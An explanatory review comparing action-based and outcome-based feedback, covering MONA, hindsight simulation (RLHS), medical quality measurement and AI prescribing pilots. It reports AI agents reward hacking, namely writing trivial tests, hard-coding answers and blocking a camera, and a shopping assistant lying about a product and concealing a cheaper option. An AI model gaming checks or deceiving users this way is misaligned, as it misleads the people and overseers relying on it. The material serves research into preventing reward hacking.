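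The theorem is about incentives and doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The agent may take the first step of a hack because that step happens to score well by itself, or it may have picked up unwanted goals before this training began. Farquhar and colleagues think finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one, which seems right, but they couldn't prove it.

MONA also does not limit an agent to copying its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action equals the value of the next state if an expert were to take over from there. At each step, the agent then chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert's own. For example, a doctor who would have recommended tablets can still approve of exercise if she correctly predicts that it will work better. However,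 the proof requires the approval to be accurate, and an overseer may lack the knowledge to make it so.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks they designed to invite multi-step reward hacking. In the first two, both methods used the same scores, but only ordinary training passed rewards back from the second step to the first.

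In the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. A second model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The task stands in for future work in which people rely on an AI system to help define success. The researchers told the Gemini model to act like a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to leave much room for learning.

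After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged. The tests were correct and the program passed them all, so both steps scored well. Later the agent settled on repeating one test and returning a fixed answer.

The MONA agent scored lower during training but higher on high-quality tests that neither agent trained on. It wrote a program that actually sorted the list. Because the agent's test-writing step was not rewarded for the program's later success, it had no incentive to write easy tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

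In the second task, an agent had to decide on loan applications without using one piece of information. That information still influenced its decisions under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, was a small simulated grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every step. The designers wanted it to push in one box. The camera would then detect the box and end the task. But the agent could also block the camera and push in both boxes. If the intended route takes 8 steps, the agent earns 0.92. If blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes 20 steps, it earns 1.80.

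Here the researchers varied how far ahead the agent looked. For the approval, they calculated the value of each position to an agent that pushed in only one box, then added random error to simulate an overseer with poor foresight. Agents that looked far ahead learned to block the camera, while fully short-sighted agents did not. Larger errors in the approval made short-sighted agents worse at the task, but even with large errors, agents with some intermediate horizon did well without cheating. A developer who didn't already know what the hack looked like would struggle to pick that horizon. When the hack was more complicated, agents could look further ahead without cheating, but Farquhar and colleagues say designers will have to guess conservatively.

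Training with MONA also corrected an agent that began by always blocking the camera. The agent learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as one trained from scratch. This suggests that MONA works by changing what training rewards, not only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the camera result using data the original researchers had released. At the end of ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did what the designers wanted 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. Heath confirmed what the released data contain but did not independently repeat the full training.

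### Approval that depends on results

One way to spare the overseer from forecasting is to freeze a copy of the agent, let the copy finish the task from the current step, and use the copy's final score as the approval. Because the copy doesn't learn, the agent can't coordinate with its future self.

The agent can still learn what the frozen copy will do. Suppose a developer used a frozen copy in the test-writing task. If the copy scores better when the tests are easy, easy tests get high approval, and the agent learns to write them. Although the training is myopic, the approval includes the reward for the finished hack. When Farquhar and colleagues tried frozen copies in the loan task, the forbidden information influenced decisions again.

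For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues order types of approval by how much they depend on results. They consider it safest for the overseer to ask whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task alone, but this rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. They usually recommend asking how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without looking at what the agent then does. An overseer who runs the agent forward in an accurate simulator gives up most of the protection, and one who waits for the real final reward is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

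Even a better forecaster can bring the problem back if the score it predicts is flawed. If the overseer asks a prediction market how well the program will score, the traders may notice that the tests are trivial and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve of the tests without knowing why the predicted score was high.

Heath tested another substitute for the overseer's foresight in the camera task, a learned approval model. It used two simple classifiers, one predicting whether an action belonged to intended behaviour and the other whether it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9 per cent of the time.

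That is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, and this one trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Most of the results also came from single runs. The classifiers had an advantage that real overseers may lack. Training the second one required someone to know which examples were hacks, while MONA is meant for cases in which nobody can tell.

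### What MONA gives up

MONA doesn't prevent *single-step reward hacking*, in which one undesired action scores well. For example, a program in the test-writing task could check for the ten expected inputs and print the ten expected answers, or a chatbot could flatter its user. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect if designers keep each step small enough to judge. They expect other methods to deal with these hacks.

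Judging plans in advance also limits the agent to strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. AlphaGo's surprising move 37 against Lee Sedol would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. In Go, where the reward is never wrong, this limit would have no benefit. When the reward may be wrong, the overseer can't tell whether a strategy that nobody understands is brilliant or scores well for a bad reason. Farquhar and colleagues think giving up both kinds of strategy will sometimes be worthwhile. In 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for existing systems, because they considered the risks limited and better monitoring a more sensible first step.

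Byrnes thinks far more could be lost. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, people audit some of an AI system's proposed steps before anyone acts on them, and each audit trains only the private thinking that led to that proposal. Byrnes agrees that this should stop developers from accidentally rewarding an agent for gradually gaining power in the real world. He also agrees that the agent will learn to make its proposals look better than they are, and may eventually give auditors false explanations they can't check. He regards this as much less dangerous than rewarding an agent for escaping human control.

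His larger complaint is that such a system might be unable to do anything important, a drawback he calls "potentially infinite". He also says that hours of unsupervised thinking could teach an agent to plan and pursue its own goals, even if every reward comes from an audit. Both worries depend on his expectation that future AI will learn somewhat as human brains do, and he says they may not apply to language models.

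### Letting raters see what happened

Liang and colleagues argue that an adviser trained on ratings of how well people expect its advice to turn out will learn to raise those expectations. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a simulated customer therefore acts on the advice and sees what happens before rating it.

The main test used an AI shopping assistant. Each customer had to choose among three products and had a firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the assistant could see the products' features. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and judged which of two assistants had given better service. For RLHS, the model was told whether the product it had bought met the requirement before it judged. Both methods used 10,000 such comparisons for training.

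Liang and colleagues measured how well the customer really did with a utility score:

$$U=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing,}\\ -1 & \text{if the product fails the requirement,}\\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price that meets it}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the cheapest 8K television costs \$1,438, buying it scores 1. Buying a different 8K set for \$1,860 scores 0.77, and buying a television without 8K scores −1.

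One pair of conversations used those prices, along with a \$1,010 set with no listed resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the \$1,010 set had 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the \$1,438 set.

The averages below are for assistants built on a small Llama 2 model and trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

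| What the assistant trained on | Average customer rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own small model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the first assistant reported satisfaction near the top of the scale, but they would have been better off buying nothing. Utility fell steadily as training on immediate ratings continued. Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

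Two hundred people then tried assistants based on a newer Llama model. Each person got one of ten shopping scenarios and one of the two assistants, rated the service, and decided whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
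| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate came from asking buyers whether they would keep or return the product. The first ratings hardly differ, so a company that surveyed customers at the end of the chat would not notice that one assistant was much worse. Participants chose among prepared questions and answers and did not spend their own money, but the difference in utility is large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

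The experiment provides less evidence about the timing of feedback than it seems to, because the hindsight raters also had more information. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether equally well-informed raters would have done just as well in advance. The assistant lied about the resolution of a television, and an overseer with the product specifications could have caught the lie before the purchase. But information of that kind wouldn't settle whether a recommendation for back pain will help, because its effect hasn't happened yet.

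### Why a poor simulator can still help

The small model in the first table simulated purchases less accurately than the large one, but using it still raised utility from far below zero to slightly above it. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer, because the simulator needn't see the conversation. Suppose it misreports one purchase in five at random. A product that meets the requirement then looks satisfactory 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one that doesn't. Good advice still scores better on average, and lying about a product doesn't make it more likely to look satisfactory.

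This protection is weaker if the errors are systematic. If the simulator wrongly treated every expensive television as having 8K, the assistant could learn to recommend expensive televisions. The simulator's judgments don't depend on the conversation, so the assistant can't change them, but it can still steer customers towards products that the simulator overrates.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees only the first $N$ steps of what follows, the comparison between two policies can be wrong by at most

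$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and 50 steps of hindsight, the error is at most about 0.05 out of a possible total of 10. With a factor of 0.99, it could be as much as 60 out of 100. A short simulation is enough for a purchase that either meets a requirement or doesn't, but not for a choice whose effects build up over years.

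Raters also miss harms they aren't shown. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two qualified, at \$770 and \$950, but the assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one and called it the only option. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable. That result would not reveal the \$180 loss, because the customer never learned about the other machine. Judging a choice requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, as well as what did happen.

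### Comparing the two methods

| | MONA | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure it addresses** | Several steps that together earn an undeserved score | Advice that raises expectations without improving results |
| **What the overseer must know** | How an action will help later work | Whether the result shown is good |
| **What else developers need** | Steps small enough to judge | A simulator with few mistakes that the agent can exploit |
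| **Failure that remains** | One action that misleads the overseer | Actions that make a bad result look good |
| **Good strategies it may reject** | Those the overseer can't foresee | Those whose benefits the simulation misses |

The medical adviser could fail in either way. MONA removes the adviser's reason to order the test that makes patients look sicker than they are, while a doctor who waits a year may reward the inflated recovery. But if the adviser uses only accurate tests and exaggerates the benefits of tablets, a doctor who believes it will approve the tablets under MONA. A year later she can see that the patient is no better.

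In a direct reply to RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues classify the flattery and overselling RLHS targets as single-step reward hacking, and argue that hindsight feedback encourages multi-step reward hacking. For future systems more capable than people, they think it is safer to judge plans in advance and use other methods, such as AI help for overseers, against single-step reward hacking.

That reply is reasonable, but their evidence doesn't settle the matter. The frozen-copy experiment shows that approval based on results can undo MONA's protection in a task with two linked steps, but it didn't test RLHS, which simulates what a customer does after receiving advice. The MONA plan also relies on help with judging, which has a mixed record when work only looks right. Liang and colleagues tested only brief consultations and acknowledge that long, many-stage processes may need more elaborate simulations.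 They ran no experiment in which an agent could tamper with the outcome raters saw.

On present evidence, judging in hindsight seems better when an agent gives a single piece of advice and can't affect how the result is measured. The case for judging in advance is stronger when an agent takes many actions and some of them could alter the measurement. People who know a result also tend to think it was more predictable than it was, so a judge who waits may blame a sensible decision for bad luck.

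An overseer could get some of the benefit of hindsight by checking existing records before rating an assistant's advice, such as a product's specifications or the results of earlier trials of a treatment. These records don't depend on what the agent does next, so using them wouldn't reward it for arranging a good-looking outcome. Checking the specifications would have caught the false claim about the television while keeping MONA's protection, but this method doesn't help when no such records exist.

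### Comparing forecasts with results

Little follow-up work has been published, and there seems to be no independent replication of RLHS. In a looser extension, *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the agent makes the forecast instead of the overseer. A language model predicts whether its answer will succeed before a checker judges it, and training then gives extra weight to answers where the prediction was wrong in either direction.

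On science questions, this reduced the model's overconfidence more than it improved its answers. With double weight on the surprising cases, 23.9 per cent of the answers the model predicted would be right were wrong late in training, compared with 34.2 per cent under the original method. Average accuracy rose only from 63.0 to 64.0 per cent, and adding extra weight at random gave 65.4 per cent.

An overseer who judges in advance could use a model's estimates of when it is wrong to decide which plans need closer study. But the model learned to make these estimates by comparing thousands of predictions with a checker's verdicts. On tasks where nobody can check the result, or where it arrives years later, the developer would have to hope that the estimates stay accurate.

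## How does medicine choose between judging treatment decisions and judging patient results?

Hospitals can check whether doctors gave the right treatment or count how many patients got better. Checking treatment is faster and requires far fewer patients, but it only works if somebody has already shown that the treatment helps. Doctors have sometimes been confident that a treatment helped when it did not.

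### Process and outcome

*Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) distinguishes the *process* of care from its *outcome*. A reviewer judging process asks, for example, whether the doctor took a full history, ordered suitable tests and had good grounds for the diagnosis. Outcomes are results such as recovery and survival. The two correspond roughly to action feedback and outcome feedback, although a process review often covers a whole case instead of one decision.

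Outcomes are an attractive measure because few people dispute that survival matters. But they depend on much besides medical care, can take decades to appear, and don't show which part of the care was at fault. They also don't separate the limits of medicine from the doctor's performance. A patient with an untreatable disease may die despite perfect care, and a reviewer judging the treatment decisions would give the doctor credit for that care.

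Donabedian considers a measure of process valid only if the process leads to better health. He describes care as a chain in which each event is a means to the next. An examination leads to a diagnosis, the diagnosis to a treatment and the treatment to recovery, and each link needs its own evidence. Following accepted standards has only what he calls "a kind of conditional or interim validity".

A reviewer also depends on the record being accurate. Donabedian cites a hospital whose pathologist reported an overgrowth of the womb's lining in 60 to 65 per cent of the tissue samples from one procedure, when the true figure was between 5 and 8 per cent. A doctor who reasoned perfectly from those reports would still have been wrong about most of the women given that diagnosis.

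Reviewers differ in strictness too. In one study, two reviewers initially agreed on whether care was optimal in 78 per cent of cases. In 11 of their 12 disagreements about medical patients, the same reviewer gave the lower rating. This matters little if both reviewers rate every hospital. In another study, one reviewer was consistently stricter, but both ranked the hospitals in the same order. Critics had a stronger complaint about a Canadian study that used different reviewers for the two regions it compared, because a difference in strictness could look like a difference in care.

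### Counting treatments and counting deaths

Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, calculated how many heart-attack patients are needed to tell a better hospital from a worse one. They considered four treatments that trials had shown to save lives: aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors. They estimated that using all four whenever appropriate could cut the death rate from 30 per cent to about 14 per cent.

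They then imagined two otherwise identical hospitals, each with 450 heart-attack patients a year. Hospital A uses none of these treatments, and hospital B uses them some of the time.

| Death rate at B (30% at A) | Approximate use of the treatments at B | Time needed if counting deaths | Time needed if counting treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 56% | 1 year | Less than 2 weeks (12 patients per hospital) |
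| 25% | 31% | 3 years | About 3 weeks (27 patients per hospital) |
| 29% | 6% | 73 years | 4 months |

The difference is so large because most patients survive without the treatments and some die despite them. Going from no use to full use of the treatments lowers the death rate by only 16 percentage points, so a 31-point gap in treatment use becomes a 5-point gap in death rates. The number of patients needed rises with the inverse square of the gap, so the smaller gap alone multiplies that number by about 39. For the smallest difference in the table, the formula used earlier for treatments A and B gives roughly 32,600 patients per hospital.

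By counting treatments, a hospital can also see what to change. If too few eligible patients get aspirin, doctors can give it to more of them, but if the death rate is high, they first have to look for a cause.

This efficiency comes from earlier outcome research. Large trials counted deaths to establish that the treatments work, so each hospital can use the result without repeating the trials. Mant and Hicks say that monitoring process is inappropriate without such evidence, and unwieldy when many parts of the process matter. Their calculation also leaves out factors such as the skill of the team that responds to cardiac arrests. A hospital could give every recommended drug and still lose patients because that team was slow.

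### Adjusting for how ill patients were

Unlike the two imaginary hospitals, real hospitals don't have identical patients. Suppose hospital C treats 800 mild cases and 200 severe ones, and loses 5 per cent of the mild cases and 30 per cent of the severe ones, for a total of 100 deaths. Hospital D treats 300 mild cases and 700 severe ones, and loses 4 per cent of the mild cases and 25 per cent of the severe ones, for a total of 187. D has nearly twice as many deaths even though it does better with both kinds of patient.

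*Risk adjustment* corrects for this by comparing a hospital's deaths with the number expected for patients as ill as its own. If D's patients had died at C's rates, 225 would have died, so D had 17 per cent fewer deaths than expected. In reinforcement learning, the advantage similarly compares the return from an action with the return expected from the same state.

The adjustment can only use what hospitals record. If D's patients are also frailer in ways nobody writes down, D will still look worse than it is. A hospital can look better by recording more illnesses for each patient, since that raises its expected number of deaths. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) lists four possible explanations for a difference in outcomes: the mix of patients, the way hospitals collected the data, chance, and the quality of care.

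Evidence on whether risk-adjusted death rates reflect the quality of care is mixed. The systematic review *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?* found 36 relevant studies, and some that used the same approach reached opposite conclusions. One found that hospitals that followed recommended care more closely had lower death rates, while another found that they did not.

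### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, so cardiologists thought suppressing the extra beats would save lives. Several drugs suppressed the beats well.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987 to test whether the drugs also prevented deaths. It studied encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to continue with the drug or take a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that 755 patients were assigned to encainide or flecainide and 743 to placebo. All of them had suffered a heart attack between 6 days and 2 years earlier.

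An interim analysis in 1989 found more deaths among patients on encainide or flecainide, and the researchers stopped both drugs after an average of 10 months. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the risk of death was 2.5 times as high as in the placebo group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The risk of dying from an abnormal heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times as high.

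The researchers continued with moricizine in a second trial, CAST II. By 1992 they had stopped that trial too because, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, deaths and cardiac arrests were more common among patients taking the drug.

Doctors rating these prescriptions in the mid-1980s would have had good reasons to approve them. The patient had extra heartbeats, a known warning sign, and a heart monitor would have shown the drug removing them. In Donabedian's terms, the link from the drug to fewer extra beats was sound, but the link from fewer extra beats to longer life was not. Because the error was systematic, more ratings from cardiologists who believed in that second link would not have exposed it.

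Individual doctors were also unlikely to discover the mistake from their own patients. A doctor who gave the drugs to 50 people like those in the trial would have seen, on average, about four deaths in ten months instead of two. Four deaths would hardly have seemed suspicious among 50 people who had recently had heart attacks. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 370 patients in each group, with random assignment so that the drugs don't go mainly to sicker patients. CAST exposed the error because it counted deaths in a controlled comparison.

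Outcome evidence can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against flecainide after a heart attack, but argues that doctors came to avoid it in other heart conditions that CAST never studied. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that, as a result, patients received other drugs with many harmful effects of their own. A rule for judging prescriptions therefore needs to specify which patients its evidence came from.

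### Learning to treat sepsis from survival records

An AI system can try to learn from patient outcomes without asking doctors which treatments are good. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors can raise blood pressure with intravenous fluids or with *vasopressors*, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they often disagree about how much of each to give.

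The AI Clinician's state summarizes the patient's condition, including vital signs and laboratory results. Its action is a pair of doses, one from five levels of fluid and one from five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. The reward comes only at the end of the record and depends on whether the patient survived. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a closely related system by Raghu and colleagues with the same 25 actions and a positive reward for survival.

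The AI Clinician learned from hospital records of what doctors had done, and treated no patients during its training. According to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Survival was best among patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations, and fell as the doses moved further away.

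A useless system could also produce that pattern, so it isn't strong evidence for the AI Clinician. Suppose a program recommends a medium dose to everyone. If doctors recognise the sickest patients and give them unusual doses, while giving typical patients medium doses, then patients whose doses match the program's advice will survive more often because they were less sick to begin with.

A similar problem affects training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* points out that these methods assume the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the result, which is rarely true. Doctors notice things at the bedside that they never record.

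Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but 100 of them look much worse in person. Doctors give those 100 a vasopressor, and 40 die instead of the 50 who would have died without it. They give none to the other 100, and 10 die. In the records, the death rate is 40 per cent with the drug and 10 per cent without it, so the algorithm learns to withhold a drug that saved ten lives. More records of the same kind would not correct this, because they would also leave out how the patients looked.

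Developers also need to estimate how well a new policy would work before anyone tries it on patients. This is *off-policy evaluation*, and a common method reweights old cases according to how likely the new policy would have been to make the same decisions. A patient's weight is

$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy, $\mu$ is the doctors' policy, and the product runs over every decision $t$ in the record. If the new policy would choose a certain dose twice as often as doctors did, that decision doubles the weight. If it would never choose that dose, the patient's weight is zero.

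One difficulty is that developers have to estimate $\mu$, because doctors don't choose doses from a written list of probabilities. Long records add to the difficulty because they rarely match the new policy at every decision. If a patient's record contains 12 decisions, and at each one the doctor has a one in four chance of giving the dose that the new policy would always choose, only about one record in 17 million would match all the way through.

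The method can also reward a terrible policy, as *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* explains with the example of a system that never treats critical patients. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, doctors treat none of the 80 mild cases, and 78 of those patients survive. They treat all 20 critical cases, and 12 survive. A system that never treats anyone agrees with the doctors only about the mild cases, so the critical cases get a weight of zero and the system's estimated survival rate is 78 out of 80, or 97.5 per cent. The doctors' rate is 90 per cent. If every critical patient would die without treatment, the system's true rate is 78 per cent.

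This case fails Jia and colleagues' coverage condition because the records contain no critical patients who went untreated. The AI Clinician's reward, survival, is about as good as an outcome measure can be, but the records don't show what would have happened under the other 24 actions.

Some researchers have responded by adding doctors' knowledge back into the reward. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, combine factors that contribute to death with key indicators from existing treatment guidelines. This gives the agent earlier feedback than survival alone, but the agent can also learn any mistakes in the guidelines. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends treating most of these systems' outputs as hypotheses and testing them on new patients before using them to guide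 care.

### Grading medical models on doctors' criteria

Developers of medical chatbots usually don't know what happened to the patient after a conversation, but they can ask doctors what a good answer should contain. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, so an answer might gain points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and lose points for recommending a dangerous dose. A language model then checks each answer against the criteria, so the score depends on the physicians' criteria and the model's judgment, not on any measurement of patients' health.

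*Med-PRM* (2025) applies process supervision to medical reasoning. A language model labelled each step of other models' solutions after consulting guidelines and other medical texts, and the researchers trained a process reward model on those labels. They tested it mainly on medical exam questions. The answer keys record what experts believe, so this test too measures agreement with current medicine. If developers had built either system in 1985, it would probably have scored suppressing extra heartbeats as correct.

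*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya. Some clinicians had an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the two groups.

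Mant and Hicks's calculation suggests one reason why. Most people who visit a clinic get better anyway, so even a real improvement in treatment may make only a small difference to recovery. Another possible reason is that some of the errors the reviewers counted didn't matter much to patients, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah that lets an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The system covers adults with mild or moderate acne and can choose only among preapproved treatments that go on the skin, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports. These limits rule out many of the worst actions in advance.

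Physician oversight decreases as the pilot goes on. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), quoting the company, gives a somewhat different account, in which two physicians independently approve each of the first prescriptions and the last stage uses a 10 per cent monthly sample. A physician would also review every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

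To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement between its system and physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. The company says clinicians had already agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases.

Agreement is action feedback. It should catch mistakes that physicians recognise, such as prescribing a drug that the patient is allergic to or missing an obvious sign of another skin disease, and during the first stage it can do so before the mistakes cause harm. But a high rate of agreement may be easy to achieve. If physicians would give the same standard cream to 90 per cent of patients, a program that prescribed it to everyone would score 90 per cent. A hundred cases is also a small test, because a system that physicians agreed with only 92 per cent of the time would still have about an 18 per cent chance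 of reaching 95.

Sampling weakens the check further. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 5 contain a serious mistake, a random 10 per cent sample has only a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of those 5, and the physician still has to notice the mistake. The extra review of side effects helps only if the patient reports one.

Reviewing prescriptions can also miss patients who should have received one but didn't. Donabedian made this point about reviews of operations, which leave out people who needed surgery and never got it. If the system wrongly tells someone that their acne needs no prescription, a physician who reviews a sample of prescriptions may never see the case.

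The requirement of no serious adverse events uses outcomes, but it can rule out only fairly common harms. If one patient in 100 had a serious reaction, the chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients would still be 37 per cent. Even 500 patients without a reaction would be consistent with a true rate of about 6 in 1,000.

Physicians' approval can't show whether patients' skin improves, but the pilot does collect some information about that. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins, that those who aren't getting the results they want move to a human clinician, and that the company sends the state monthly reports including "any outcomes they've observed". Such reports could reveal a treatment that often irritates the skin. They are less useful for deciding whether the AI prescribes as well as a doctor, because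 acne can improve by itself and disappointed patients may stop checking in.

Utah has already had a dispute about this kind of oversight. An earlier pilot with a company called Doctronic lets AI renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board urged officials to suspend the pilot in April 2026. Reported incidents ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", but reviewers had judged them against supervising clinicians' decisions. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), pointed out that the AI must pass cases with conflicting information to a physician. This requirement protects patients when the AI detects a difficult case, but not when it is confidently wrong.

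The state's 12-month contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), states that it is not an endorsement of the technology. It also allows the company to share anonymised data with outside auditors. Acne suits a more demanding test because treatments usually show their effects within months. The company could randomly assign willing patients to the AI or to a physician, photograph their skin after 12 weeks, and have dermatologists compare the photographs without knowing who had prescribed the treatment.

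## How can policy decisions and forecasts be judged when results take years?

A government that expands preschool may wait twenty years to learn what the children earn as adults, while a dermatologist can photograph a patient's skin after 12 weeks. The economy will have changed for other reasons by the end of those twenty years, and nobody can see what the same children would have earned without preschool.

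Governments also make few decisions of the same kind. Suppose policy A has a 70 per cent chance of success and policy B has 60 per cent, and a government could try each once, though usually it can try only one. A would succeed and B fail 28 per cent of the time, and the reverse would happen 18 per cent of the time. In the other 54 per cent, both would succeed or both would fail, and the government would learn nothing about which is better.

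### Outcome bias

When the result arrives, it can distort people's judgement of the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain from a heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His doctor went ahead. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had faced the same odds both times.

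This is *outcome bias*, which means letting the result affect the rating of a decision when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. Seven of the eight students asked about it afterwards said outcomes shouldn't count. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successful decisions higher. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a 2023 replication, repeated the experiment with 692 people.

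In the medical cases, a student might suspect that the doctor knew more than the description revealed, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take \$200 or an 80 per cent chance of \$300, which is worth \$240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the decision to take the \$200 at 9.3 if the gamble would have won and 15.1 if it would have lost.

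Weighted by the odds, those ratings average 4.7 for gambling and 10.5 for taking the \$200. An agent trained on them would learn to take the \$200, which pays \$40 less than gambling on average. Outcome bias may not be the cause, since people may prefer a sure thing, but collecting more of these ratings would not teach the agent to maximise its winnings.

The bias also affects whom people trust. In another experiment, students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each would win \$20 if the card drawn was red. The classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red ones, than after a red card. But when the classmate switched after a red card and won again, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate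 choose for them in future and 1 became less willing. When the classmate switched after a black card and lost again, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

A different mistake, *hindsight bias*, appeared in a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, which Baron and Hershey cite. People who knew how a situation had turned out overestimated how likely that result had seemed to people who didn't know. The students who rated the heart operation knew that the risk was 8 per cent, so they could be unfair to the doctor without misjudging the odds. A reviewer of a failed policy usually has no such figure and can make both mistakes.

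### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey don't conclude that reviewers should ignore results. A result can be evidence about what the decision maker knew, if the reviewer doesn't know that already. Suppose half of all policy advisers are careful, and that careful advisers' recommendations succeed 70 per cent of the time and careless ones' 50 per cent. After one failure, the probability that the adviser was careful falls from 50 per cent to

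$$\frac{0.5\times0.3}{0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.5}=37.5\text{ per cent}.$$

A reviewer who had already checked everything the adviser knew would have no reason to lower their opinion.

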